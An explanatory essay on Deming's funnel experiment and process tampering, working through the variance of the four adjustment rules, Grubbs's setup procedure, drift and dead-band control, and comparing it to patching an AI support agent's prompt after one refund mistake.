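# Deming's Funnel Experiment and the Habit of Patching an AI Agent's Prompt After Every Failure

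## The funnel experiment and the meaning of tampering

Deming's funnel experiment is a classroom demonstration from statistical quality control, the study of how to reduce variation in a process's results. An operator repeatedly drops a marble through a funnel at a target, and the marble stops in a slightly different place each time. If the operator moves the funnel after each drop to correct the last miss, the marbles scatter more widely than if the funnel had stayed put. The statistician W. Edwards Deming used the experiment to warn managers against this kind of adjustment, which he called tampering. People who run AI agents have a similar habit of adding a line to an agent's written instructions each time it fails at a task.

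### The apparatus and the four rules

In *Tampering Dynamics*, Georgantzas and Orsini describe a stand that holds the funnel at a fixed height above a sheet of gridded paper, with the target at the centre of the grid. The marble rolls down the inside of the funnel, drops and rolls a little further, and the operator uses a pen to mark where it stops. The aim is to get it as close to the target as possible. In a chapter summary of *The New Economics For Industry, Government & Education*, Martin describes Deming's own version, which uses a table, preferably with a cloth on it, and starts with 50 drops with the funnel held still. The operator then repeats the exercise under each of three ways of moving the funnel, marking the spots with a different symbol.

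Deming described the experiment in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) and *The New Economics* (1993). The Deming Institute writes that Deming devised it, but he credited Lloyd S. Nelson, director of statistical methods at Nashua Corporation, a company Deming advised. According to a history from NZOQ, the New Zealand Organisation for Quality, Nashua hired Nelson away from General Electric on Deming's recommendation.

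Four adjustment rules tell the operator where to put the funnel before the next drop:

1. Leave the funnel where it is, over the target.
2. Measure how far from the target the marble stopped, and in which direction. Move the funnel the same distance the opposite way, starting from wherever the funnel now stands.
3. Measure the miss in the same way, but start from the target. If the marble stopped 3 cm to the right of the target, the funnel goes 3 cm to the left of the target, no matter where it stood before.
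4. Set the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped.

People tend to choose Rule 2. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, has a student fire a toy dart gun at a vertical line on the blackboard and then asks the class where to aim next. At least some students always say to aim left if the dart went right. Usually someone who has done some rifle shooting disagrees.

The reasoning behind rule 3 is only slightly different. In *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, Pyzdek reconstructs it as the belief that if the last measurement was 10 units too high, the next should be 10 units too low, because the average ought to equal the target. Rule 4 is easier to understand in the case of a worker who tries to match the colour of the previous piece. That worker has given up on the target and is aiming for consistency.

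Rules 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because they give the same first move, but their second moves differ. Suppose the funnel starts over the target, and chance carries the first marble 3 cm to the right of the funnel and the second 2 cm to the right of the funnel's new position.

| Rule | Funnel after first drop | Second marble stops | Funnel after second drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over the target | 2 cm right | over the target |
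| 2 | 3 cm left | 1 cm left | 2 cm left |
| 3 | 3 cm left | 1 cm left | 1 cm right |
| 4 | 3 cm right | 5 cm right | 5 cm right |

Some web pages misstate rule 3. Deming wrote the last error as z and moved the funnel to minus z, measured from the target. Pyzdek's excerpt leaves out the minus sign, so the funnel moves to z, where the marble stopped, and rule 3 becomes identical to rule 4. The excerpt still describes a wild oscillation, which only the version with the minus sign produces. Anyone who simulates the experiment from such a page will get a random walk from both rules and no oscillation.

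Two drops are too few to show the harm. Over many drops, as in the 1,000-drop simulation that accompanies Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment*, rule 1 gives the tightest cluster and rule 2 gives a similar but wider one. Under rule 3, the marble swings from one side of the target to the other, further each time, and leaves a bow-tie pattern. Under rule 4, it drifts away from the target and does not return.

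The result is surprising because the operator under rule 2 is careful, and every correction is exact and in the right direction. But the funnel started over the target, so the miss came from the marble's roll, and the next marble will roll differently. Correcting for the miss moves a funnel that was already in the right place. Better results have to come from changing the apparatus. Deming's suggestions, in Martin's summary, were to lower the funnel, lay a thicker cloth, or use a steel ball with a magnet at the target.

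### Stable processes and their causes of variation

A process is stable if the average of its results and the amount they vary both stay the same. The fixed funnel is a stable process. After 50 drops, you can draw a circle that nearly all later marbles will stop inside, even though you can't predict exactly where each one will stop.

The variation in a stable process comes from common causes, which are built into the process and affect every result. In the funnel experiment they include friction, the height of the drop and the way the marble rolls on the cloth. A special cause comes from outside the usual process, as when somebody bumps the table or swaps the marble for a chipped one. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories first drew this distinction, calling the two kinds "chance" and "assignable" causes. In May 1924 he sketched the first control chart, a plot of results over time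 with limits that help to tell the two apart. Concern about over-correction also predates the funnel experiment. According to *EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control*, Shewhart took up the problem because the managers of a Western Electric plant had noticed that adjusting their processes often made matters worse.

A stable process can still turn out defects at a steady rate for years. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, remarked that a process can be stable in a climate of "mild but uniform carelessness". Stability can't be taken for granted either. In manufacturing, he wrote, people achieve it by tracking down special causes one at a time.

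Tampering, in Deming's sense, is adjusting a stable process in response to single results, as if each had a special cause. He applied the word mostly to conscientious people trying to correct something they had seen go wrong, without the suggestion of bad faith it carries in ordinary English.

Deming collected examples for each of the three harmful rules. His examples of rule 2 include changing company policy because of the latest attitude survey and reacting to a customer's complaint. In SPC for Excel's *Over-controlling a Process* (2006), Bill McNeese adds a case from a chemical company where he once worked. An operator sampled plastic resin from a dryer every two hours and turned the heat up if the moisture was above 0.2% or down if it was below. Neither the operator nor the managers realised that these adjustments were making the moisture more variable.

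Deming's examples of rule 3 come largely from outside the workplace. They include a gambler who raises the bet to cover losses, and drug enforcement, where a successful crackdown raises the price, which draws in more drugs. His example for rule 4 was a worker who trains a replacement, who then trains the next one. Each small misunderstanding is passed on, and no one goes back to the original. Cutting each board to the pattern of the last one has the same flaw.

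Deming's 1975 paper includes an example that is closer to the agent owner's habit than the funnel is. A trucking company sent a driver a letter after every mistake, such as signing for ten cartons when the shipper had handed over nine. The letter was the same whether it was the driver's first mistake of the year or the fifteenth. Over one year, 150 drivers made 617 mistakes, about four each. Deming asked how the mistakes would be distributed by chance alone, as if every driver drew beads from one large bowl containing a few black ones. By that test, the seven drivers with twelve or more mistakes did not belong to the common system, and even their totals turned out to be explained by hard routes or unusually high mileage. The company had been sending the other 143 drivers letters about mistakes that Deming attributed to the system.

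Variation from common causes can still have an explanation and a remedy. Deming tells of a small shoe manufacturer whose sewing-machine operators lost much of their day to rethreading. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness. But every operator on every machine had the same trouble, and a few tests traced it to the cheap thread the owner had been buying. Better thread ended the problem. The owner found this common cause by looking at what all the stoppages had in common, and would never have found it by correcting operators one stoppage at a time.

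Deming attributed 85% of trouble to the system in 1975, and later about 94%. He offered the earlier figure only as an indication of what he had seen in his own practice. These figures can't be used to estimate how often an AI agent fails because of the system rather than another kind of cause.

The opposite error is to treat every failure as noise, and a person who does this will sooner or later ignore a broken machine. Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) restates Deming's pair of mistakes for hospital managers. The first is to blame a special cause for what the system produces anyway, for instance by faulting a nurse for a late discharge when the patient transport team was short-staffed. The second is to blame the system for a result that had a special cause, such as a laboratory's turnaround time suddenly doubling after a software update. Anyone can avoid the first mistake by never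 adjusting anything, or the second by adjusting every time, but nobody can avoid both. Deming advised keeping the combined loss small, and used Shewhart's control limits to do it. The funnel experiment concerns only the first mistake, in a process that is stable by design. Many industrial processes drift, and for those adjustment can help.

### An agent and a refund

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions for doing things outside the conversation, such as looking up an order, editing a file or making a payment. Before it starts, the model reads a prompt, part of which changes with each task. The rest, called the standing prompt, stays the same across tasks and sets out the agent's job, policies and manner. Coding agents usually take some of their standing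 instructions from an instruction file, a text file with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent reads at the start of each session. A prompt patch is an instruction that somebody adds or rewords in the standing prompt because of a failure they observed.

Patches are popular because the prompt is in plain language and takes a minute to edit. The owner of an agent typically cannot retrain the model, and may need a programmer to change the tools.

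An agent's results vary even when nobody changes anything. The program that runs the model usually picks each next word partly at random from the likely ones, and customers word the same request differently. So an agent that handles a request correctly on Monday may get it wrong on Tuesday with the same model, tools and prompt. The marble's landing spot similarly varies even when the funnel stays still. An agent's results can also vary because of special causes, such as a tool that stops working or a supplier that replaces the model with a new version.

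In an invented example, an online shop has a support agent that answers customers' messages. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and pass a conversation to staff. Its standing prompt includes the shop's policy that customers may return goods for a refund within 30 days. A customer asks to return a kettle 33 days after ordering it and 27 days after it arrived. The shop has always counted from delivery, but the agent counts from the order date and refuses.

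After the customer complains, the owner reads the conversation, pays the refund by hand and adds an instruction to the prompt telling the agent to count the 30 days from delivery, never from the order date. The next refund request goes through without trouble, so the owner concludes that the instruction worked.

The refusal could have at least three explanations. The agent may nearly always count from the delivery date, and this was one of the rare runs in which it did not. In that case the failure is ordinary variation, like a marble that rolled a little far. Or the order system may have failed to return a delivery date that morning, so the agent used the only date it had. That failure has a special cause, which the new instruction does not address. Or the agent may count from the order date every time because the prompt never told it otherwise, and this customer was the first to complain.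 That fault is built into the process, like the shoemaker's cheap thread, and the new instruction might remove it. The refusal reads the same in all three cases, and because the owner looks only at conversations that end in a complaint, he does not know how many other refund requests the agent has got right.

So the owner changed the process because of a single result, without knowing whether the process was stable, just as the operator does under rule 2. But the owner also added a missing fact about the shop's policy to the prompt, and moving a funnel adds no such information, so it is unclear whether the edit was tampering.

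## How the four adjustment rules change the variance

Knowing how much harm an adjustment does to a process that needed none helps us judge whether the shop owner tampered. For the funnel, we can calculate that harm exactly with a few lines of algebra.

### Where the variance comes from

Consider only the left-right direction, since the same argument works separately for the other one. Put the target at zero and count distances to the right as positive. Before drop k the funnel stands at position fₖ. The marble then rolls a distance eₖ from the point below the funnel and stops at

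zₖ = fₖ + eₖ

The distances eₖ are the errors, which the operator can't control. They average zero and are independent, so knowing how far one marble rolled doesn't help predict the next roll. Their variance, σ², is their average squared size. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is in centimetres and is roughly the size of a typical error. The funnel starts over the target, so f₁ = 0. If you repeated the whole experiment many times, the results at any given drop would average zero under all four rules, so the variance of zₖ is the average squared miss at drop k.

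The operator has to place the funnel before the marble falls. The position fₖ can therefore depend on earlier errors but not on eₖ, and since the variances of independent quantities add,

variance of zₖ = variance of fₖ + σ²

The σ² comes from the apparatus and is the same wherever the funnel stands. The variance of fₖ is zero if the funnel stays over the target and positive if it moves. So if the errors are independent and the funnel starts over the target, no formula for moving it can do better than rule 1, which leaves it alone. The harm done by each of the other rules depends only on how far it moves the funnel from the target.

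These results don't require the errors to follow a bell curve. Georgantzas and Orsini simulated a marble that rolls in a random direction for a random distance of up to an inch, with every distance equally likely, and the same algebra applies.

### The rules, line by line

Under rule 1, fₖ is always zero and zₖ = eₖ. The variance is σ², and each result is independent of the others.

Under rule 2, the operator subtracts the last miss from the funnel's current position:

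fₖ₊₁ = fₖ − zₖ = fₖ − (fₖ + eₖ) = −eₖ

zₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − eₖ

Moving the funnel 3 cm left to cancel a 3 cm roll to the right shifts the next result 3 cm left, in addition to the next marble's own error. Every result after the first therefore combines the previous marble's error, with its sign reversed, and the current marble's error. Each error has variance σ², so the result has variance 2σ².

In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, David Hardt compares constant adjustment to a dog chasing its tail, because even a sound process always misses its target by a little.

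After an error of size e, rule 2 leaves the funnel a distance e from the target, so the average squared miss on the next drop is σ² + e², compared with σ² if the operator had done nothing. Correction therefore does the most harm after the largest errors, which are also the ones most likely to make someone move the funnel.

Georgantzas and Orsini instead attribute the extra variance to the funnel's moves, which they say accumulate from drop to drop and amplify the randomness. The algebra doesn't support this for rule 2, because the moves cancel and the funnel is never further from the target than the size of the last error. Deming's label for rule 2, "Memory 1", which they quote, fits better because the funnel's position depends on only one past error.

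Neighbouring results under rule 2 share an error, which is added in one result and subtracted in the next. Their covariance is −σ², and dividing by the variance of 2σ² gives a correlation of −1/2. Results further apart share no error and are uncorrelated. Because of the negative correlation, two neighbouring marbles stop on opposite sides of the target two times in three, rather than about half the time. Three successive errors can come in six orders of size, and only two of these, a steady rise and a steady fall, put both results on the same side.

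Under rule 3, the operator ignores where the funnel stands and measures the correction from the target:

fₖ₊₁ = −zₖ

zₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − zₖ

The first few results are z₁ = e₁, z₂ = e₂ − e₁ and z₃ = e₃ − e₂ + e₁. Each is the sum of all the errors so far, with alternating signs, so the variance at drop k is kσ². The standard deviation is 10σ by the hundredth drop.

Rule 3 corrects for the funnel's offset twice. Bringing the funnel back over the target removes the offset. Subtracting the whole miss, part of which came from that offset, removes it again and leaves the funnel equally far out on the other side. If the marble stopped rolling at random, it would keep landing at the same distance from the target, alternating between left and right. The correlation between drops k and k+1 is −√(k/(k+1)), which is −0.71 for the first two drops and −0.995 by the hundredth. Deming labelled this rule "No memory"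 because the operator doesn't need to know where the funnel was, but each result still includes every error since the start.

Rule 4 puts the funnel where the last marble stopped:

fₖ₊₁ = zₖ

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + eₖ₊₁

Under rule 4, each result is the sum of all the errors so far, which makes the sequence a random walk, and the variance of the kth result is again kσ². At every drop, the average squared distance from the target is the same under rules 3 and 4, although rule 3 produces a bow tie and rule 4 produces a drift. Reversing the sign of every second result under rule 3 also gives a random walk. Because a random walk can head back towards its starting point for a while, the swings under rule 3 widen on average but not at every drop.

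Under rule 4, the marble follows a random walk, which on a line or a flat surface eventually comes back close to where it started. SPC for Excel describes the marble as going off in one direction and never returning. That isn't strictly true, but the average wait for a return is infinite, so an operator shouldn't count on one.

### The same errors under all four rules

Rosetta Code's *Deming's funnel*, a programming exercise, supplies a fixed list of 100 errors for each of the two directions. The table applies all four rules to the first 15 errors in one direction. Under rule 1 each result equals the error, so the rule 1 column also lists the errors.

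| Drop | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.533 | −0.533 | −0.533 | −0.533 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.803 | 0.803 | −0.263 |
| 3 | 0.859 | 0.589 | 0.056 | 0.596 |
| 4 | −0.043 | −0.902 | −0.099 | 0.553 |
| 5 | −0.205 | −0.162 | −0.106 | 0.348 |
| 6 | −0.127 | 0.078 | −0.021 | 0.221 |
| 7 | −0.071 | 0.056 | −0.050 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 0.275 | 0.346 | 0.325 | 0.425 |
| 9 | 1.251 | 0.976 | 0.926 | 1.676 |
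| 10 | −0.231 | −1.482 | −1.157 | 1.445 |
| 11 | −0.401 | −0.170 | 0.756 | 1.044 |
| 12 | 0.269 | 0.670 | −0.487 | 1.313 |
| 13 | 0.491 | 0.222 | 0.978 | 1.804 |
| 14 | 0.951 | 0.460 | −0.027 | 2.755 |
| 15 | 1.150 | 0.199 | 1.177 | 3.905 |

Drop 10 shows the mechanism most clearly. The marble's own error was only −0.231, so under rule 1 it would have stopped close to the target. Under rule 2, however, the operator had moved the funnel to −1.251 to offset the ninth marble's own error of 1.251. The tenth marble therefore stopped at −1.482, the worst result in the rule 2 column.

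Over all 15 drops, though, rule 2 looks almost harmless. The average squared miss is 0.37 under rule 1, 0.41 under rule 2, 0.43 under rule 3 and 2.35 under rule 4. Rule 2 did this well partly by luck, because the last four errors were all positive and each correction cancelled part of the error that followed. Correcting would be a good idea if errors regularly came in runs like that, as they do when a process drifts. Here the run was chance, so these drops alone show little about rule 2's long-run effect on the variance.

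Over the full 100 drops, the results come much closer to the theory. Rosetta Code reports standard deviations of 0.715 under rule 1 and 1.037 under rule 2 in this direction, and 0.646 and 0.900 in the other. Rule 2 therefore multiplied the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, by 2.10 in the first direction and 1.94 in the second. Rule 3 gave standard deviations of 7.99 and 4.78.

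Rule 4's figures, 1.59 and 3.93, measure the spread around the marbles' average position, which had moved 3.13 from the target in one direction and 5.42 in the other. They are lower than rule 3's figures, but they leave out that shift. The square root of the average squared distance from the target is 3.51 and 6.70, so rule 4 did better than rule 3 in one direction and worse in the other. Rules 3 and 4 are equally bad in theory, and these errors give no reason to think otherwise, although Rosetta Code's introduction ranks rules 2, 3 and 4 as successively worse.

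### Doubled variance and a 41% wider circle

Articles about the funnel give different figures for how much rule 2 increases the variation, but some of them are compatible. SPC for Excel reports that the circle of marbles is about 41% larger and that the variance doubles. Both are true because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and √2 is about 1.41. People sometimes round the 41% to 40%.

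Cleary's *Wanda Ring's Strategy Goes Awry* includes a multiple-choice question about a technician who corrects a machine by the full distance of each result from the average. Cleary identifies this as rule 2 and says it increases the variance by about 50%. The correct increase is 100%, which is not among the four options.

A standard deviation 41% larger makes rare bad results much more common. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, and a marble counts as a reject if it stops more than 3σ to the left or right of the target. About one marble in 370 is a reject with the funnel fixed, compared with about one in 30 under rule 2.

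Averages can make tampering look like an improvement. Georgantzas and Orsini divide 200 simulated drops under each rule into 50 groups of four and plot each group's average on a control chart. Practitioners who see such charts ask why the averages stay so close to the centre line under rule 2, and even closer under rule 3. The averages look close partly because the extra variation within each group widens the chart's limits.

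Averages of four neighbouring results vary less under rules 2 and 3 than under rule 1. When four neighbouring results are added under rule 2, the errors in the middle cancel, leaving the last error in the group minus the error just before the group began. The average of four therefore has a variance of σ²/8, half the σ²/4 it would have under rule 1. Under rule 3, any two neighbouring results add up to a single error, so the average of four again has a variance of σ²/8, even while the marble swings widely from side to side.

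A manager who saw only these averages would think the adjustments were working, even though someone who receives a single result gets no benefit from an opposite error in someone else's. The manager might be right about rule 2 for a product that people blend before using, such as a powder that goes from a dryer into a large silo.

### Correcting only part of the miss

A cautious operator might move the funnel by only a fraction of the last miss. This fraction is called the gain, g. Leaving the funnel alone is a gain of 0, and rule 2 is a gain of 1. Hardt and Siu's *Cycle to Cycle Manufacturing Process Control* proposes a related scheme for machines whose parts can be measured properly only once they are finished. The scheme is to measure each part and then change the machine's input before the next one.

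With gain g, the funnel moves to

fₖ₊₁ = fₖ − g·zₖ = (1 − g)·fₖ − g·eₖ

Some of the old position now survives each move, so the funnel carries traces of many past errors, with the older ones fading. After enough drops its variance settles at a value V that the next move leaves unchanged. Since fₖ and eₖ are independent,

V = (1 − g)²·V + g²σ²

Collecting the terms in V gives V·g(2 − g) = g²σ², and so V = gσ²/(2 − g). Adding the marble's own σ² gives the variance of the results:

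variance of zₖ = σ² + gσ²/(2 − g) = 2σ²/(2 − g)

| Gain | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | σ |
| 0.1 | 1.05σ² | 1.03σ |
| 0.2 | 1.11σ² | 1.05σ |
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 1.15σ |
| 1 | 2σ² | 1.41σ |
| 1.5 | 4σ² | 2σ |

The added variance falls faster than the gain does. Correcting half of each miss adds a third of σ², and correcting a fifth adds only a ninth. Small corrections to a stable process are still a mistake, but they add little variance.

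Gains above 1 increase the variance sharply. At 1.5 the variance is four times what it would be with no adjustment, and at 2 it keeps growing. Nobody would choose such a gain for the funnel, where the operator can measure exactly how far it moves. On a machine, someone can apply one by accident by turning a dial without knowing how strongly it affects the result.

The correlation between neighbouring results is −g/2, where g is the gain. With a gain of 0.2, the correlation is only −0.1, and an operator would need about 400 results to distinguish it clearly from chance. Tampering at a low gain is therefore hard to detect from the results alone.

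### A classroom test with a catapult

Real people don't follow an adjustment rule exactly. Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, had three student volunteers fire a small catapult from a table top, without telling them what the exercise was for. One launched the ball, one read the distance from a tape on the floor, and one wrote it down. The catapult's initial settings were meant to give an average distance of about 80 inches.

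In the first round, the team left the settings alone. In the second, they tried to hit a target distance of 80 inches and could change the stretch of the rubber band, the elevation, the ball's seat and other settings. Before the third round, they made simple improvements, such as holding the catapult steady, releasing the ball the same way each time and watching the landing area. They then fired without a target.

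Shraim measured the spread by the distance between the upper and lower limits on a control chart. It was 11.1 inches in the first round, 28.1 in the second and 8.9 in the third. The spread in the second round was about 2.5 times that in the first, which is an increase of about 150%, not the 250% stated in the paper.

Even so, this is more than rule 2 alone would produce. Shraim calculated the limits from the differences between neighbouring launches, which exaggerates the spread when results tend to alternate. Under rule 2, the difference between two neighbouring results is eₖ₊₁ − 2eₖ + eₖ₋₁, which has variance 6σ², compared with 2σ² without adjustment. Limits based on these differences would widen by a factor of √3, or 1.73, rather than 1.41, taking the students from 11.1 inches to about 19.

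They reached 28.1. If overcorrection caused the whole excess, the formulas above give a gain of about 1.5, which is plausible for people guessing how far to stretch a rubber band. But each change of setting may also have introduced errors, and with one team and a few dozen launches, chance could account for some of the difference. The experiment is therefore less useful for estimating a particular multiplier than for showing that chasing a target can make results much more variable.

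The smaller spread in the third round fits Deming's advice to work on the apparatus, although practice may also have helped. Shraim argues that a large practice effect would have reduced the variation in the second round too. But the students were adjusting the catapult in that round, and the extra variation from those adjustments could easily have hidden any improvement in their technique.

The students' adjustments did bring the average launch closer to 80 inches, from 82.1 in the first round to 78.9 in the second. But they could have done this without adjusting after every shot. Georgantzas and Orsini describe how a marksman sights in a rifle by clamping it in place, firing several rounds, measuring the distance from the centre of the group to the target, and then adjusting the sights. If the students had moved the catapult once, by the average miss over 25 launches, chance error in that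 average would have added only σ²/25 to the variance of later shots, compared with the σ² that rule 2 adds.

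## When adjusting after a result is the right thing to do

Rule 1 is best only if the funnel starts over the target and the errors are independent. In many factories at least one of these conditions fails, and an operator who refuses to adjust then gets worse results than one who corrects sensibly.

### The objection from process control

MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted that active control can increase the variance. But he argued that the conditions for this are uncommon in continuous process industries such as oil refining and bulk chemicals, where engineers had used active control with excellent results for decades. Singer and Ben-Gal (2007), in *The Funnel Experiment*, restated his point by saying that rule 1 holds only if the process is stable. They also mentioned semiconductor plants that adjust the settings for some wafers using measurements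 of earlier ones.

*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) explains that disturbances in a chemical plant tend to last because new raw material mixes with what is already in the tank, and because plants recover and reuse chemicals. If one batch is too thick, the next probably will be too, so the error is partly predictable. The statistician George Box argued in *Quality Improvement* (1991) that some drift is normal everywhere and a stable world is only a concept, because machine parts wear and operators gradually change how they work.

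A supporter of Deming can answer that the right response to a drift is to find its cause. If a bearing is wearing out, an operator who nudges the machine back every hour keeps the results acceptable but leaves the worn bearing in place. MacGregor himself made this complaint in 1988. Vander Wiel and colleagues quote him comparing automatic control to "bandaids" that cover up faults the plant ought to fix in the process.

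People also adjust processes that need no adjustment. In the MIT lecture, Hardt recalls a study of what he thinks was a large mineral-processing plant, where the operators were always changing the settings. With management's agreement, a Harvard Business School professor had the controls disconnected. The operators kept typing in new numbers, which no longer had any effect, and the variance went down, though Hardt gives no figures. He came to the subject believing that feedback could solve any problem, but now puts it last, after standard procedures, control charts and experiments to make the process less sensitive.

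This reply is right about the order of work, and Box agreed with it. But it doesn't help with causes that nobody can remove affordably, such as Box's examples of changes in air temperature, humidity and feedstock quality. A refinery can't make all its crude oil identical. Wheeler (2023), writing from the control-chart side, accepts in *Can We Adjust Our Way to Quality?* that adjustments can reduce variation when they respond to real changes in the process.

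Correcting for such changes isn't tampering in Deming's sense, because the process isn't stable. Hunter, in *Rethinking Statistics for Quality Control with George Box*, expects many people who know Deming's ideas to call Box's adjustments tampering anyway. He advises measuring what the adjustments do and stopping if they make things worse.

### A funnel that starts in the wrong place

Suppose the errors are still independent, but the funnel starts a distance d to one side of the target, and the operator doesn't know d. Under rule 1, that offset stays in every result. Rule 2 removes it after one drop, but every later result has twice the variance it would have under rule 1.

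Frank Grubbs published a better procedure in 1954, and a journal reprinted it in 1983. The operator corrects the whole of the first miss, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on. The first result is z₁ = d + e₁, so the first correction moves the funnel to

f₂ = d − z₁ = −e₁

The offset has gone, and the first marble's error has taken its place. The second result is z₂ = −e₁ + e₂, and correcting half of it gives

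f₃ = −e₁ − ½(e₂ − e₁) = −(e₁ + e₂)/2

After n results, the funnel's remaining setting error is minus the average of the first n errors. Because those errors are independent, the setting error has variance σ²/n, and the next result has variance σ²(1 + 1/n).

The table starts the funnel 2 units to the right and uses the first five errors from the Rosetta Code list.

| Drop | Funnel before | Marble stops | Share corrected | Funnel after |
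|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.47 | all | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1/2 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 1/3 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.24 | 1/4 | −0.14 |
| 5 | −0.14 | −0.34 | 1/5 | −0.07 |

The third correction moved the funnel away from the target because the third marble happened to roll a long way. The operator corrected for only a third of that miss, so the damage was small.

The marksman who moves the sights once, after n rounds, ends up with the same remaining error of variance σ²/n, but all n rounds carry the full offset. That doesn't matter on a rifle range, but it does when the rounds are manufactured parts for sale. *The Harmonic Rule for Process Setup Adjustment with Quadratic Loss* (Trietsch, 1998) reports that Grubbs proved his procedure minimises the expected squared miss at every step. *Process setup adjustment with quadratic loss* (2000) adds that the procedure suits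 easy and cheap adjustments, and extends it to cases where measuring and adjusting cost money.

Even a real offset d may be too small to be worth correcting. Over a run of 20 parts, Grubbs's procedure adds (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/19)σ², or about 3.5σ², to the expected sum of squared misses. Rule 2 adds 19σ². Leaving the machine alone adds 19d² after the first part, so it is better than Grubbs's procedure if d is below about 0.43σ.

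The operator doesn't know d, but may know from earlier set-ups how large such offsets tend to be. If they average zero and have variance v, the best share of the nth miss to correct is

1/(n + σ²/v)

When set-up errors are typically as large as the marble's own errors, v = σ² and the shares are a half, a third, a quarter and so on. If v is very large, the formula gives Grubbs's original procedure, so it makes sense for someone who knows nothing about where the funnel stands to correct the whole first miss. If v is zero, the formula gives rule 1, so it makes sense for someone who is certain that the funnel stands over the target to leave the funnel alone. *A unifying view of some process adjustment methods* derives Grubbs's procedures in a similar way from the Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as noisy measurements come in.

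The shop owner's prompt would be like the misplaced funnel if it had never told the agent how to count the 30 days.

Grubbs's procedure assumes that nothing moves after the set-up. If someone bumps the table after 50 drops, the next correction removes only 1/51 of the new offset, and half of the offset remains after 50 more drops. If the process keeps moving, the gain (the fraction of each error that a correction removes) has to stay well above zero.

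### An average that drifts

Suppose that between drops the funnel slips by a small random distance wₖ, which averages zero, is independent of everything else and has variance rσ². Here r is the ratio of the slip's variance to the variance of the marble's own errors. With r = 0.01, a typical slip is a tenth of a typical error, too small to notice in any one result. But the slips accumulate, and after 100 of them the funnel is typically one σ from where it began.

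An operator who corrects with gain g now moves the funnel to

fₖ₊₁ = (1 − g)·fₖ − g·eₖ + wₖ

The variance of the funnel's position settles at a value V for which V = (1 − g)²·V + g²σ² + rσ². Solving for V and adding the marble's own σ² gives

variance of zₖ = σ²[1 + (g² + r)/(g(2 − g))]

With r = 0 this is the earlier formula for a stable process. With any drift at all, a gain of zero makes the fraction infinite, because an uncorrected funnel wanders without limit. A high gain tracks the drift closely but also chases the marble's errors. The best compromise satisfies g² + rg − r = 0, so

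best g = (√(r² + 4r) − r)/2

and at that gain the variance is σ²(1 + r/g).

| Drift r | Best gain | Variance at best gain | Variance with full correction | Variance after 100 slips, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.03σ² | 2.00σ² | 1.10σ² |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 1.105σ² | 2.01σ² | 2.00σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.37σ² | 2.10σ² | 11σ² |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.62σ² | 3.00σ² | 101σ² |

For about the first 100 results at r = 0.01, never adjusting works better than correcting every miss in full. After that it works worse, and it keeps getting worse. Correcting about a tenth of each miss beats both over any long run. Full correction isn't the best gain in any row, even when the funnel slips as far between drops as the marble rolls.

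Box gives an example with a thin metallic coating. The target thickness was 80, the process drifted badly, and other efforts to stabilise it had failed. The operator could change the deposition rate, and each unit of rate changed the thickness by 1.2 units. For a reading of 92, which is 12 too high, the correction on the chart was to lower the rate by 2. This reduces the thickness by 2.4, a fifth of the miss. In Box's calculation, adjusting this way after every reading cut the average squared miss more than fivefold. By the formula above, a gain of 0.2 is best for a drift of r = 0.05.

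On a drifting process the average is always changing, so the operator with this chart has to estimate how far it has moved and cancel that much, without waiting for a reading that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. Box compared this to keeping a car near the middle of its lane. Control limits instead help someone decide whether anything has changed, and Box compared their use to a significance test. An operator who waits for a significant deviation before correcting a drifting process can end up much further off target than necessary.

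Singer and Ben-Gal say that Box and a colleague, Tim Kramer, proposed adjusting a process only after an out-of-control signal. That is hard to reconcile with Box's 1991 warning against waiting for such a signal when a process needs regulating.

The gain doesn't have to be exactly the best value. At r = 0.01, a gain of 0.2, about twice the best value, gives a variance of 1.14σ², and a gain of 0.05 gives 1.13σ². Compared with the best gain, the lower one reduces the variance of the corrections by 72% and increases the variance of the results by about 2%. *Discrete Proportional-Integral Control with Constrained Adjustment* (Luceño and Box, 1994) reports a similar tradeoff for more elaborate schemes, in which a minor increase in the variance of the results allows a very large reduction in the amount of adjustment.

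### Adjustments that cost something

Turning a valve costs almost nothing if the operator is standing beside it, but changing a cutting tool means stopping the machine, which costs about the same whether the correction is large or small. Box and Gwilym Jenkins worked out in 1963 that when each adjustment has a fixed cost like this, the cheapest policy is to do nothing while the process stays within a range around the target, called a dead band.

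*A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) describes how a dead band works. After each result, the operator updates a forecast of how far off target the next one will be if nobody adjusts. The forecast is a weighted average of past results, with the most recent counting most. The operator leaves the process alone until the forecast crosses a limit of the band, then makes an adjustment that cancels the whole forecast deviation. A single extreme result usually moves the forecast only a little, so it seldom triggers an adjustment by itself.

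The width of the band depends on two costs. Let being off target cost a times the squared deviation, and let each adjustment cost C. In the drift model, the forecast takes random steps of variance rσ². If the limits are at ±L and L is several times the size of a typical step, the forecast takes about L²/(rσ²) results to reach one of them, and its average square on the way is about L²/6. The cost per result that depends on L is therefore about

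aL²/6 + C·rσ²/L²

which is smallest when L⁴ = 6C·rσ²/a. Because L enters to the fourth power, an adjustment that costs sixteen times as much only doubles the best width. A rough idea of the costs is enough.

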